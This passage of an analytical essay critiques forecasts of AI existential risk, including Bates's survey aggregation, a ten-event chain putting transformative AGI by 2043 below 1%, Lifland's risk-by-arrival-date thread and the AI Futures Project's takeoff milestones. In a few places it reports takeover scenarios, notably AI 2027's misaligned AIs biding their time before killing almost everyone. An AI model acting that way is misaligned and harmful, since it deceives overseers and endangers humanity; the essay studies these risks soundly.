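These average only 25%. Averaging Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's answers premise by premise lowered their total in the same way. In general,

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two answers rise and fall together. Here it is 16 percentage points, and independent sampling sets it to zero. If people who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be optimistic about the next, the covariance would be negative and independent sampling would make the average too high.

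The geometric mean of the products is 9% whether or not the pairs stay together, so it conceals the problem completely. The geometric mean of odds conceals part of it, falling from 17% to 13%. Bates's survey follows the same pattern:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

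Missing answers explain some of the difference between the rows. After a commenter suggested the comparison, Bates calculated the figures for whole respondents and concluded that mixing might be cutting the result roughly in half. Bates did not consider this a "showstopper" when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

Bates had listed correlation as a weakness in the essay, calling the method "incredibly brittle" to it, and agreed in the comments that this was the strongest argument against the result. In reply, Bates published the correlations between the survey answers, which were stronger than chance would produce. Most of them involved the question about alignment, though, and Bates judged independence a reasonable assumption. The essay also includes a run that merges some closely related premises, leaving four. Very low risks became somewhat less common in that run, while the geometric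 mean of odds hardly changed. The small change in the geometric mean is weak reassurance, because it is the average that correlation affects less.

The clustering is clearer in a count Bates gave in the comments. Ten people gave at least one answer below 10%. Five of them gave exactly one, and the other five gave 14 between them. Assuming everyone answered all six questions, 24% of respondents gave at least one such answer, but drawing the same answers independently would put one in at least 37% of simulated chains. Independent sampling therefore let a few very optimistic people influence many more chains than their numbers justified.

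The headline estimate also depends heavily on extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation that the essay had overlooked.

Sevilla thought the independence assumption was the core problem and would have calculated each forecaster's total first, then pooled the totals by their odds. In this survey, that method gives 2.3% if each total is the product of a person's six answers, but 23.2% if it is their direct estimate. Bates took the closeness of 18.7% and 23.2% as evidence that respondents were consistent, but those figures come from different calculations. When both are averaged the same way, the result for the products is about a tenth of the result for the direct estimates. A few people with tiny products may explain much of the gap. The gap is also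 what Yudkowsky would predict if splitting the event into stages had made people's answers too low.

One commenter found the headline hard to reconcile with Bensinger (2021), *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, whose 44 respondents worked on long-term AI risk. Their mean answers to two questions were about 30% and 40%, and none answered as low as 1.6%. Bates replied that almost everyone in the new survey had also given a higher figure, and that experts on the Fermi paradox had all made the same kind of mistake before 2018. But that reply relies on the analogy with aliens, which doesn't apply to probabilities.

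### The dispute over conjunctive models

Some critics objected to Carlsmith's structure itself. One raised the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that Bates's sampling makes it worse by letting a few low answers lower the result too much. The critic expected the same survey to produce a much higher risk with a disjunctive model, and thought that result would be just as unreliable.

Another commenter filled six premises with random numbers between 10% and 90%. The products of such numbers average 1.6%, the same total that Soares expected from people who put all six premises near 50%. Bates's headline figure matches this average only by coincidence, because the comparable survey figure is the arithmetic mean, which is 9.65%.

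Bates replied that a model should multiply probabilities where events have to happen together and add them where they are separate routes. Bates also said that critics who think Carlsmith's model describes the wrong world should publish their own instead of calling conjunctive models inherently biased. Bates had looked for models with a probability at every step and found eleven sets of estimates, all from Carlsmith or his reviewers and all using the same six premises. Two critics had linked to arguments for disjunctive risk, but Bates pointed out that neither link contained a model anyone could run.

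This is a fair demand, since a published alternative would let people compare the assumptions directly. But the lack of a rival model doesn't justify the 1.6% estimate. It is no evidence that Carlsmith's model covers every route to catastrophe, and even if the model did, the errors in averaging and sampling would remain.

Reporting what happens in "most worlds" also makes an outcome look less likely if it needs several things to go right. Suppose humanity's survival required both premises in the nine-world example to hold. The median chance of survival would be 0.8%, and a pessimist could say that the risk is above 99% in most worlds, although the average risk would be 81%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related argument about a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and catastrophe. It argues that someone with no information about the layers should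 think catastrophe more likely than it first appears, because of how the layers are related.

The critic of conjunctive models proposed building several models, weighting each by its plausibility, and averaging their results. The average would be 19.7% with a weight of 80% on Bates's chain, which gives 9.65%, and 20% on an invented disjunctive model that gives 60%. Bates agreed that uncertainty about the model's structure deserved its own analysis but was not convinced that accounting for it would raise the estimate of this risk. A model with more routes to catastrophe might, for example, give a higher probability of deliberate misuse, which the Future Fund's question did not count.

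## A ten-event chain that put transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%

Carlsmith treated the arrival of advanced AI as a single premise, which he put at 65% by 2070. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders split the arrival of transformative AGI into ten events and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. They wrote the paper for the same Open Philanthropy contest as Bates's essay. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. Sanders, who commented on Bates's result, was an engineer at OpenAI and had placed highly in several forecasting competitions.

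### The ten events

The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and set the cost of human work at $25 an hour. A superhuman AI that cost thousands of dollars an hour to run would not qualify, and neither would a cheap AI that couldn't do manual jobs.

Every event has a deadline of 2043, and each probability assumes the events above it.

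| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent algorithms for transformative AGI. | 60% | 60.0% |
| 2. They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans. | 40% | 24.0% |
| 3. Inference costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent. | 16% | 3.84% |
| 4. They invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale. | 60% | 2.30% |
| 5. They massively expand the production of chips and power. | 46% | 1.06% |
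| 6. Regulation does not derail progress. | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it. | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. Wars do not derail it. | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics do not derail it. | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions do not derail it. | 95% | 0.40% |

The event concerning inference (running an AI after training) divides the cumulative probability by six on its own. The deadline also matters a great deal, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI substantially better odds after 2043.

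The 0.4% covers only the arrival of transformative AGI, but any estimate of catastrophe risk that uses it as a factor will also be small. If transformative AGI carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, the chain would give 0.4% × 20%, or 0.08%, by 2043. One critic thought this was the wrong milestone to watch, because safety depends on whether an AI could take over, which is a much lower bar than doing nearly every job at human cost. If the futures without transformative AGI carried a 2% risk from such an AI, they would add 99.6% × 2%, or about 2.0%, which is about 25 times the chain's 0.08%. Despite forecasting a low chance of transformative AGI by 2043, Sanders expected AI to become wildly more powerful over the coming decades and called AI safety an important and neglected problem.

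### Shared causes and derailments

The first five events share causes. Better algorithms can make an AI quicker to train and cheaper to run. A cheap and capable AI makes chip factories and power plants more profitable to build, and it can help engineers design robots. One critic saw the five events as aspects of a single trend.

Sanders agreed that AI progress, inference cost and manufacturing are "massively correlated", but said the conditional probabilities already accounted for this. For example, he and Allyn-Feuer would have given chips and power a far lower probability than 46% if they hadn't assumed that the earlier events had happened. They also assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would face more danger from war, regulation and engineered pandemics, and less from natural pandemics.

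Some of the probabilities do not look fully conditional on the earlier events in the chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.5% chance of a severe depression each year, or about 10% over 20 years, so the table's 95% for event 10 implies that half of these depressions would derail progress. A critic doubted that depressions would occur at the historical rate in a world where AI already did a fifth of today's work. The critic also thought only about one in ten financial crises would seriously damage AI progress. That change alone would raise event 10 to 99% and barely change the total probability.

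War matters more. Much of the 30% chance of derailment by war comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But the probability of event 8 is conditional on event 5, and if chip production has expanded massively, Taiwan is probably less critical. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and conceded that the estimate might rely too heavily on where factories are now.

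The next table raises several of the conditionals one after another. The new values are illustrative.

| Change, added to those above it | Total |
|---|---|
| Published figures | 0.4% |
| Inference cost from 16% to 50% | 1.2% |
| Faster learning from 40% to 80% | 2.5% |
| Chips and power from 46% to 80% | 4.3% |
| Regulation and war from 70% to 90% each | 7.2% |

Changing the probability of the third event alone is enough to raise the estimate above the 1% in the title, but raising it above 10% requires changing more than five events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to try their own numbers and predicted that they would find 10% hard to reach. They are right if the reader accepts the ten events.

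The derailment probabilities also depend on how early the other events happen. Sanders explained that event 8 is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. Since he expected it to arrive late if it arrived by then at all, even a short delay could be enough to miss the deadline. Someone who expects the technology to be ready by 2033 should therefore raise the probabilities of events 6 to 10 as well as the first five, because a war that delayed it by five years would still leave time before 2043.

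### Optional steps and missing routes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, and said their estimate would be unfair if they had overlooked parallel paths or used probabilities that weren't fully conditional. They thought they had avoided both mistakes.

One critic compared Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average as 1 in 2⁵, or 3%, on the assumption that each of the five must be above its own average. For five independent bell curves the right answer is 50%, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. The critic pointed out that this doesn't help. Conditioning gives the correct chance that all five are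 above average, but the sum can be above average even when some of the five aren't.

The paper allows for some of these trade-offs. Event 3 requires software and hardware combined to become at least 100,000 times more efficient, so a breakthrough in one can compensate for slow progress in the other, and the estimate averages over a wide range of possible computing needs. The objection is stronger for trade-offs between events. If algorithms are very efficient, the same number of chips can do far more work, and another critic thought the world would probably have enough chips by 2043 without expanding production.

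That critic also thought AI didn't need to learn faster than humans. Sanders answered that neither fast learning nor a sufficient supply of chips was certain, so each should have a factor below 100%. This doesn't address the objection, because a step can be very uncertain and still warrant a factor near 100% if AGI could arrive without it. Suppose fast learning has a 40% chance, and in half of the cases without it, AGI learns at a human pace and still arrives by 2043. The factor should then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, which raises the total to 0.7%.

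Sanders thought fast learning would usually be necessary because, if people don't build AGI until 2038, it will have only a few years to learn nearly every human job. A computer can quickly play millions of games of Go against itself, but an AI learning to teach children to swim has to wait and see how the children do. His critics replied that thousands of copies could practise at once and pool what they learned, and that 20 years is ample time for humans to learn most jobs.

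They disagreed in a similar way about robots. One critic thought that a sufficiently powerful AI could do physical work with existing machines. Sanders pointed out that many people would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them, which suggests that the robot bodies aren't good enough. I think this is the best evidence either side offered on robots, because it doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

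The largest disagreement was about AI that speeds up its own development. Several critics expected AI to take over much of AI research before 2043, which would make every later event easier. Sanders thought the effect would be modest until AI was close to transformative. He estimated that OpenAI had about 400 employees. If AI did half their work, they could do the work of 800, but they would still have to wait for computing time to run experiments. He also warned against circular reasoning. If training the first AGI takes an enormous number of chips, that AGI can't help build them.

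A small chance that Sanders is wrong about this would dominate the forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI greatly accelerates its own development, and that in those futures each of the first five events has a 90% chance and the five derailment events together have 75%. In the other 90%, the published figures hold. The total is

0.1 × 0.9⁵ × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.004 = 4.8%,

and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the fast futures. As with the invented candidate who might be strong, the answer depends mostly on a hidden common cause that has no line in the table.

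Another critic pointed out that the chain includes five ways to derail progress but none to put it back on track. An international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive AGI, or a surge of investment might each do so. If each had an independent 5% chance of getting a world to transformative AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise miss the deadline, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%. The critic admitted that getting back on track is harder than being derailed if most worlds would miss the deadline by decades. Sanders accepted that he and Allyn-Feuer had not given these scenarios an explicit probability, and that including them would produce much higher numbers.

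One commenter made a less specific version of the multiple-stage objection, imagining a skilled forecaster whose chance of not underestimating a stage falls from 90% at the first to 50% at the sixth. Multiplying the six chances gives an 8% chance of underestimating none of the stages, so by this argument the final estimate is almost certainly too low. The argument is itself a chain of six guessed probabilities, and it ignores that an overestimate at one stage could offset an underestimate at another.

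Sanders thought the other side was overconfident. He said that he and Allyn-Feuer were unsure about every event, and that the total was small because they had multiplied these uncertain probabilities together. But a total of 0.4% means 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043, and giving middling probabilities to ten events is modest only if transformative AGI really requires all ten.

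### The events against the record to 2026

The forecast runs to 2043, but self-driving cars already offer a test of event 3. Its 16% probability rests partly on a comparison with the brain, in which Sanders allowed about a million computer operations each time a synapse, a connection between brain cells, fires. A critic took this to mean roughly 10²⁰ operations a second for a whole brain. Even a thousandfold reduction, which the critic read the paper as giving only a 20% chance, would leave 10¹⁷. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, it would need 10¹⁶, but the critic put the computers in the self-driving cars of 2023 at about 10¹⁴. On these figures, such cars should not be able to drive as well as people, however much data they learn from.

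Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its published analyses found that they have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The brain comparison therefore greatly overestimates the computing needed, unless the cars now carry about a hundred times as much computing power or driving needs much less than a tenth of a brain. Sanders had said he could be persuaded to lower the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of event 3 and bring the total for the chain to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

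Self-driving was also his main example of slow learning, and the evidence supports him better on this point. Waymo needed many years and a large fleet to reach its current level. It has also had to recall its software several times, so unusual situations still cause trouble.

One critic pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could already produce text much more cheaply than a person paid $25 an hour. Prices for text of the same quality have fallen steeply since. But Event 3 concerns nearly all tasks, and the paper never denied that AI could do some of them cheaply.

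The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on a wider range of work relevant to event 1. It gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have become much more capable since then, but even a perfect score would not show that event 1 had happened, because the test covers only work done on a computer.

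The expansion of chip production is well under way. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has grown several-fold since 2023, though revenue reflects prices as well as volume. The chips also need electricity and data centres to run in, and residents in many parts of the United States have opposed new data centres. This opposition could slow event 5 and make event 6 less likely.

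Event 4 remains the least tested of the first five. It requires affordable machines that can do most physical jobs, and a driverless taxi does only one. Sanders's observation about remote operators suggests watching for companies that hire large numbers of people to work through robots, which would mean the robots' bodies are good enough, regardless of the state of the AI.

Three and a half quiet years say little about the derailments. If their combined risk is spread evenly over the 20 years, getting this far without one raises the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to 45%. Someone who made that change, and also raised algorithms to 90% and inference cost to 50% in response to the record, would get

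0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.45 = 2.2%.

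## One milestone with a risk that depends on its arrival date

Carlsmith asked whether advanced AI would arrive by 2070, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked about 2043. A forecaster who thinks the danger depends on when AGI arrives can instead divide the future into periods and estimate the risk if AGI arrives in each one. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022), one of Carlsmith's reviewers, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to do this. He knew of no earlier survey that had asked how the risk varies with AGI's arrival date.

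### Lifland's five periods

Lifland, posting as elifland, answered his own question four minutes after asking it. For each period, he estimated the chance that AGI would arrive then and the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if it did. The last column shows what the running total would be if the risk were 50.45% in every period.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Risk if it does | Contribution | Running total | Running total, flat risk |
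|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% | 0.5% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% | 5.45% | 4.5% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% | 20.85% | 18.7% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% | 33.35% | 31.3% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% | 50.45% | 50.45% |

The total of 50.45% matches the rough 50% that Lifland started from. This is only a consistency check, because he had based the five figures on his overall view. All five risks also lie between 45% and 65%, so the total had to fall in that range whatever probabilities he gave the arrival dates.

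The arrival probabilities add up to 100%, so "after 2060" must include futures in which AGI never arrives. If those futures made up 8 of its 38 percentage points and carried no risk from AGI, the total risk would fall to 46.9%.

Lifland explained the slope by dividing the 50% chance of success into three kinds of future. In 10% of futures, common-sense safety efforts are enough, and the date hardly matters. In another 20%, researchers solve the alignment problem mainly through hard technical work. A later date would give them more time and let the field grow, though it might also mean less time to work with powerful systems. In the remaining 20%, they also get a lot of help from governance and coordination that slow AI down. Lifland wasn't sure a later date would help with this, because the leading developers might by then be people unconcerned with alignment, though there would probably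 be more warning shots. He concluded that the date matters "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", and his risks fall by only five points from each period to the next.

With this slope, AGI before 2040 contributes 20.85 points of risk, compared with 18.7 under a flat risk, and AGI after 2040 contributes less by the same amount. The total is unchanged because the flat risk of 50.45% is the average of Lifland's five risks, weighted by the chance of arrival in each period.

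### Steeper slopes

Around 40 people entered their own risk estimates in the thread's poll, and most thought the arrival date mattered more than Lifland thought it did. The median estimate falls from 87% for AGI before 2025 to 34% for AGI after 2060, excluding one accidental double vote. Two people who answered for both periods thought a late AGI would be more dangerous, one of whom gave 28% for the earliest period and 63% for the latest.

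The forecasting website Metaculus opened the same question that October, under the title *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022). Its forecasts also fall steeply, though its last period ends in 2099. The next table combines each set of risks with Lifland's arrival probabilities. The figures in brackets are for a flat risk with the same total.

| Risks from | Five risks, earliest to latest | Due to AGI before 2030 | Due to AGI before 2040 | Total |
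|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 65, 60, 55, 50, 45% | 5.5% (4.5%) | 20.9% (18.7%) | 50.5% |
| Poll medians | 87, 74, 65, 46, 34% | 6.8% (4.4%) | 25.0% (18.3%) | 49.4% |
| Metaculus | 50, 50, 28, 16, 15% | 4.5% (2.0%) | 12.3% (8.2%) | 22.0% |

The poll's total is almost the same as Lifland's, but more of it comes from AGI before 2040. The Metaculus total is less than half of Lifland's, but its risk from AGI before 2030 is nearly as high as his. On the Metaculus figures, AGI has a 37% chance of arriving before 2040, and that possibility accounts for 56% of the risk.

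### From arrival to catastrophe

These running totals are based on the date when AGI arrives, and the catastrophe itself may come years later. When a reader asked whether a misaligned AGI would always cause a catastrophe, Lifland said he hadn't meant to imply that. He thought humanity very likely had to solve alignment at some point, but he wasn't confident that the first misaligned AGI would be dangerous enough to cause one. So a catastrophe he counts under 2030–2040 might come from a stronger system built in the 2040s.

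*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo published with colleagues in 2025, includes a gap of this kind. In the ending where developers keep racing, superintelligence arrives in 2027 but kills almost everyone only in 2030. Lifland explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026) that the AIs wait because they first want to be sure they can survive without people.

To turn the totals into a dated risk curve, a forecaster has to add this gap between AGI and catastrophe. Scott Alexander estimates it in his chain from AGI to a point of no return. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year within each period, and every catastrophe comes exactly three years later. On Lifland's figures, the risk by 2040 is 16.2%, compared with 20.85% with no gap. With a ten-year gap it is 5.45%, because an AGI that arrived after 2030 would not yet have caused a catastrophe. The gap doesn't change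 the total risk over all time, which is 50.45%.

### Why a later AGI might be safer or more dangerous

The usual argument that later arrival is less risky is that people will have had longer to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the alignment problem would take about 50 years to solve. The paper describes both numbers as very uncertain, and they would change with the number of researchers and the difficulty of the remaining problems. Between the 2025–2030 and 2040–2060 periods, Lifland's risk estimates fall by about 0.4 percentage points a year and the Metaculus forecasts by about 1.5.

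A late date may also be a sign of safer conditions without causing them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI will take longer to automate AI research and will also improve more slowly afterwards. Slower improvement gives institutions more time to react, and it lets developers use trusted, weaker AIs to monitor stronger ones. A government that postponed AGI by ten years would gain ten years to prepare, but it wouldn't make AI harder to improve. The delay might therefore reduce the risk by less than the slope in a forecast suggests.

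Other conditions could make a late AGI more dangerous. The 2022 paper describes a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers have become so cheap that small teams could build a superintelligence. More teams would then be racing, many of them without the money for safety staff, and agreements between them would be harder to reach. War between major powers could also end cooperation on AI. Forethought adds that current methods may be unusually safe, because today's AIs learn from human text and so gain a deep understanding of human values. An AGI that arrives soon will probably come from these methods, while a later one might come from a method that teaches AIs much less about people. Even so, Forethought thinks AI takeover is probably less likely if AGI arrives later.

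Some risks may be lowest when the milestone arrives neither early nor late. In Forethought's note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill estimate the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. Taylor gives 24% if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 20% if it does so by 2035 and 25% if it does so by 2045. MacAskill's figures are about 20%, 13.5% and 20%. Both think a US lead is most likely if the date is early, and Taylor thinks the risk of a coup in the US is also highest then. Both think a late date makes a decisive Chinese lead more likely, and that such a lead would make extreme concentration of power more likely. The estimates are rough, but a forecaster who counts this outcome as an AI catastrophe may find that the risk falls and then rises as the arrival date gets later.

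One participant in the 2022 thread, who expected AGI soon, was surprised by how high their risk estimates for late arrival were. They realised that AGI could arrive in 2042 for very different reasons. The technology might be hard to build, in which case they thought humanity would probably be all right. Or a frightening accident in 2025 might lead to a 15-year ban that ends when North Korea builds AGI. Computing would be cheap by then, and very fast progress would follow. If these two futures were equally likely and had risks of 30% and 70%, the right risk estimate for AGI arriving in 2042 would be 50%, although neither future has that risk. The participant was fairly confident that an early AGI would be very dangerous, but very unsure about a late one.

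A well-planned delay might be much safer than either of these futures. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, proposes one in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under such a plan at roughly 15%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. In the 2022 poll, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 75% if AGI arrived in 2030–2040 and 50% if it arrived in 2040–2060. Some of the difference may come from a change of mind or from the wording, since the poll asked about AGI and existential catastrophe rather than superintelligence and total catastrophe. But the difference is large enough to suggest that he thinks the reason for a late arrival matters at least as much as the date.

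### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

Lifland's 2022 figures imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050. Many people in the field now expect it much sooner. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, answered a survey about risk and when AGI might arrive. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

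| Question | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2034 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2030 | 2026–2040 |

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. They asked when this would become feasible, whether or not employers adopted it. The definition includes manual work, and one respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Lifland's thread gave no definition, so some of the difference between 2050 and 2033 may come from what people meant by AGI.

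Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. A straight-line fit to the AGI dates accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. A random sample of 59 people would show a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time if there were no relationship.

Even a strong correlation would not show that anyone thinks a later AGI is safer. Suppose a pessimist expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 60% whatever the date, while an optimist expects it in 2040 and puts the risk at 10% whatever the date. Earlier dates would correlate with higher risks, although neither person thinks the date affects the risk. Each person in the 2022 thread was asked for a risk in every period, which avoided this problem.

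The survey's risk question also covers catastrophes unrelated to AI, and it stops at 2100. Someone who expects AGI late may give a lower figure partly because less time remains for a catastrophe before 2100. This effect is probably small, since every respondent's 50% date was 2045 or earlier. Because the dates span such a narrow range, the survey also provides little evidence about AGI arriving after 2060, which the thread's participants considered least dangerous.

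Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. People who doubt that AGI is near or dangerous are also unlikely to become leaders in the field, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe.

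The newer dates make a large difference to estimates that use the dated risk curve. Suppose, roughly in line with the survey's medians, that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, 50% in 2030–2040, 15% in 2040–2060 and 10% after that. The next table combines these chances with the risks from 2022.

| Risks from | Due to AGI before 2040, old dates | Due to AGI before 2040, new dates | Total, old dates | Total, new dates |
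|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 20.9% | 42.5% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| Poll medians | 25.0% | 51.0% | 49.4% | 61.3% |
| Metaculus | 12.3% | 26.5% | 22.0% | 30.4% |

The risk from AGI before 2040 roughly doubles in every row. The totals rise much less, and they wouldn't change at all if the risk were the same for every arrival date. They rise by the largest percentage with the Metaculus figures, where the risk falls most steeply as the arrival date gets later.

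But the 2022 risk estimates may not suit the newer arrival dates. Lifland gave AGI only an 8% chance of arriving in 2025–2030, so to estimate the risk for that period he had to imagine AI progressing much faster than he expected. For someone who now gives that period a 25% chance, AGI in 2029 would be less surprising, and so weaker evidence of an unusually fast and dangerous takeoff. The shorter time to prepare would still raise the risk, though. Updating the thread properly would require new risk estimates for each period, which the 2026 survey didn't collect.

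## The AI Futures Project's milestones from automated coding to superintelligence

Lifland's 2022 survey dated one milestone, AGI. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates the time between several milestones in the final period before superintelligence. In April 2025, its median estimate of the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about a year. The project has since rebuilt its model and moved its dates both earlier and later, largely because its members changed their minds about how much AI speeds up AI research. None of its models includes a probability of catastrophe, so a dated risk curve can use their dates but needs risk estimates from another source.

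### Four milestones and three gaps

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2027. That was their most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told AXRP that the overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. For the forecast behind the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed that the first of four milestones arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and asked how soon the other three would follow:

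1. A superhuman coder does the coding involved in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company can afford to run 30 of them for every human researcher.
2. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better still. Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
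4. A superintelligence has a lead of that kind at every cognitive task.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long humans would need to cross it without help from AI, with a fixed number of researchers and no increase in computing power. They then estimated how many times faster the AI available at each milestone would make software progress.

| Milestone | Speed-up | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) | Median date (80% range) |
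|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The 15% covers the possibility that coding is the last skill AI needs, so that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 25% to a case in which developers only have to build new training exercises, which would take people about two years. They gave 30% to each of two cases that would take about five years, one in which the new training needs much more computing power and one in which the missing skill is an unsolved scientific problem.

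The speed-up of 5 is much smaller than the speed-up in coding, which Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 100. Even if researchers could get code instantly, they would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. To get the overall figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied five guesses, such as a factor of 1.5 to 3 for concentrating the company's computers on its best project. The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

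The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which the forecasters thought was too high. They used 25 instead, based mainly on surveys of AI researchers. In one of those surveys, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated the overall speed-up from a similar workforce at about 5 on average, but their estimates for the separate causes multiplied to about 14. Multiplying several speed-ups can apparently inflate a forecast, just as multiplying several middling probabilities can shrink one. Here the forecasters could compare the product with a direct estimate, which they trusted more.

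### How four years become four months

If AI made progress exactly 5 times faster throughout the first gap, four human-only years would take 9.6 months. At 25 times faster they would take less than two months. The true speed-up starts at 5 and ends at 25, and Kokotajlo and Lifland let it grow by the same percentage for each equal step of progress, so halfway across the gap it is the square root of 5 × 25, or about 11. Adding up the time for all the steps gives

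4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5 = 0.40 years,

or 4.8 months. The 15% chance that the gap is zero brings the median down from 4 human-only years to about 3.4, which takes four months. This is how March 2027 leads to July 2027.

The same formula converts the second gap's 19 years of human research into 3.6 months and the third gap's 95 years into 1.9 months. The three medians add up to about nine and a half months, which would put superintelligence around the end of 2027, but the published median is April 2028. When distributions are lopsided, the median of the total generally differs from the sum of the medians. Each gap can be only a few months shorter than its median but decades longer, and a long delay in any one of them delays superintelligence.

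The dates also assume that the speed-ups are known, a limitation Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to fix. If all four speed-ups were half as large, every gap would take twice as long, and the total would rise from nine and a half months to nineteen. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their medians were about half a year for the first gap and a year for the second, compared with a little under four months each in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast.

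### Gaps that are long or short together

Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the second and third gaps from an estimate of how much research it would take to go from an AI that matches the company's median researcher to a superhuman one. They put this at five human-only years, on top of about ten years' worth of research already done, so the total stock of research has to grow by half, to 15 years. The second gap is a jump in skill twice as large, so the stock has to grow by half two more times, to 22.5 and then 33.75, which takes about 19 human-only years. The jump in the third gap is 1.5 times as large as the second, so it requires three more increases by half, or about 80 years. The simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives the published median of 95 years for the third gap.

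If the initial five years were really ten, the stock would have to double each time instead of growing by half:

| Median researcher to superhuman researcher | Second gap | Third gap | Calendar time for both gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 human-only years | 19 years | 80 years | 5 months |
| 10 human-only years | 60 years | 560 years | 23 months |

Doubling one input more than quadruples the combined calendar length of the two later gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave this input a correlation of 0.8 with the human-only length of the first gap. So if the superhuman AI researcher arrives late, the forecast dates for the milestones after it should move much later too.

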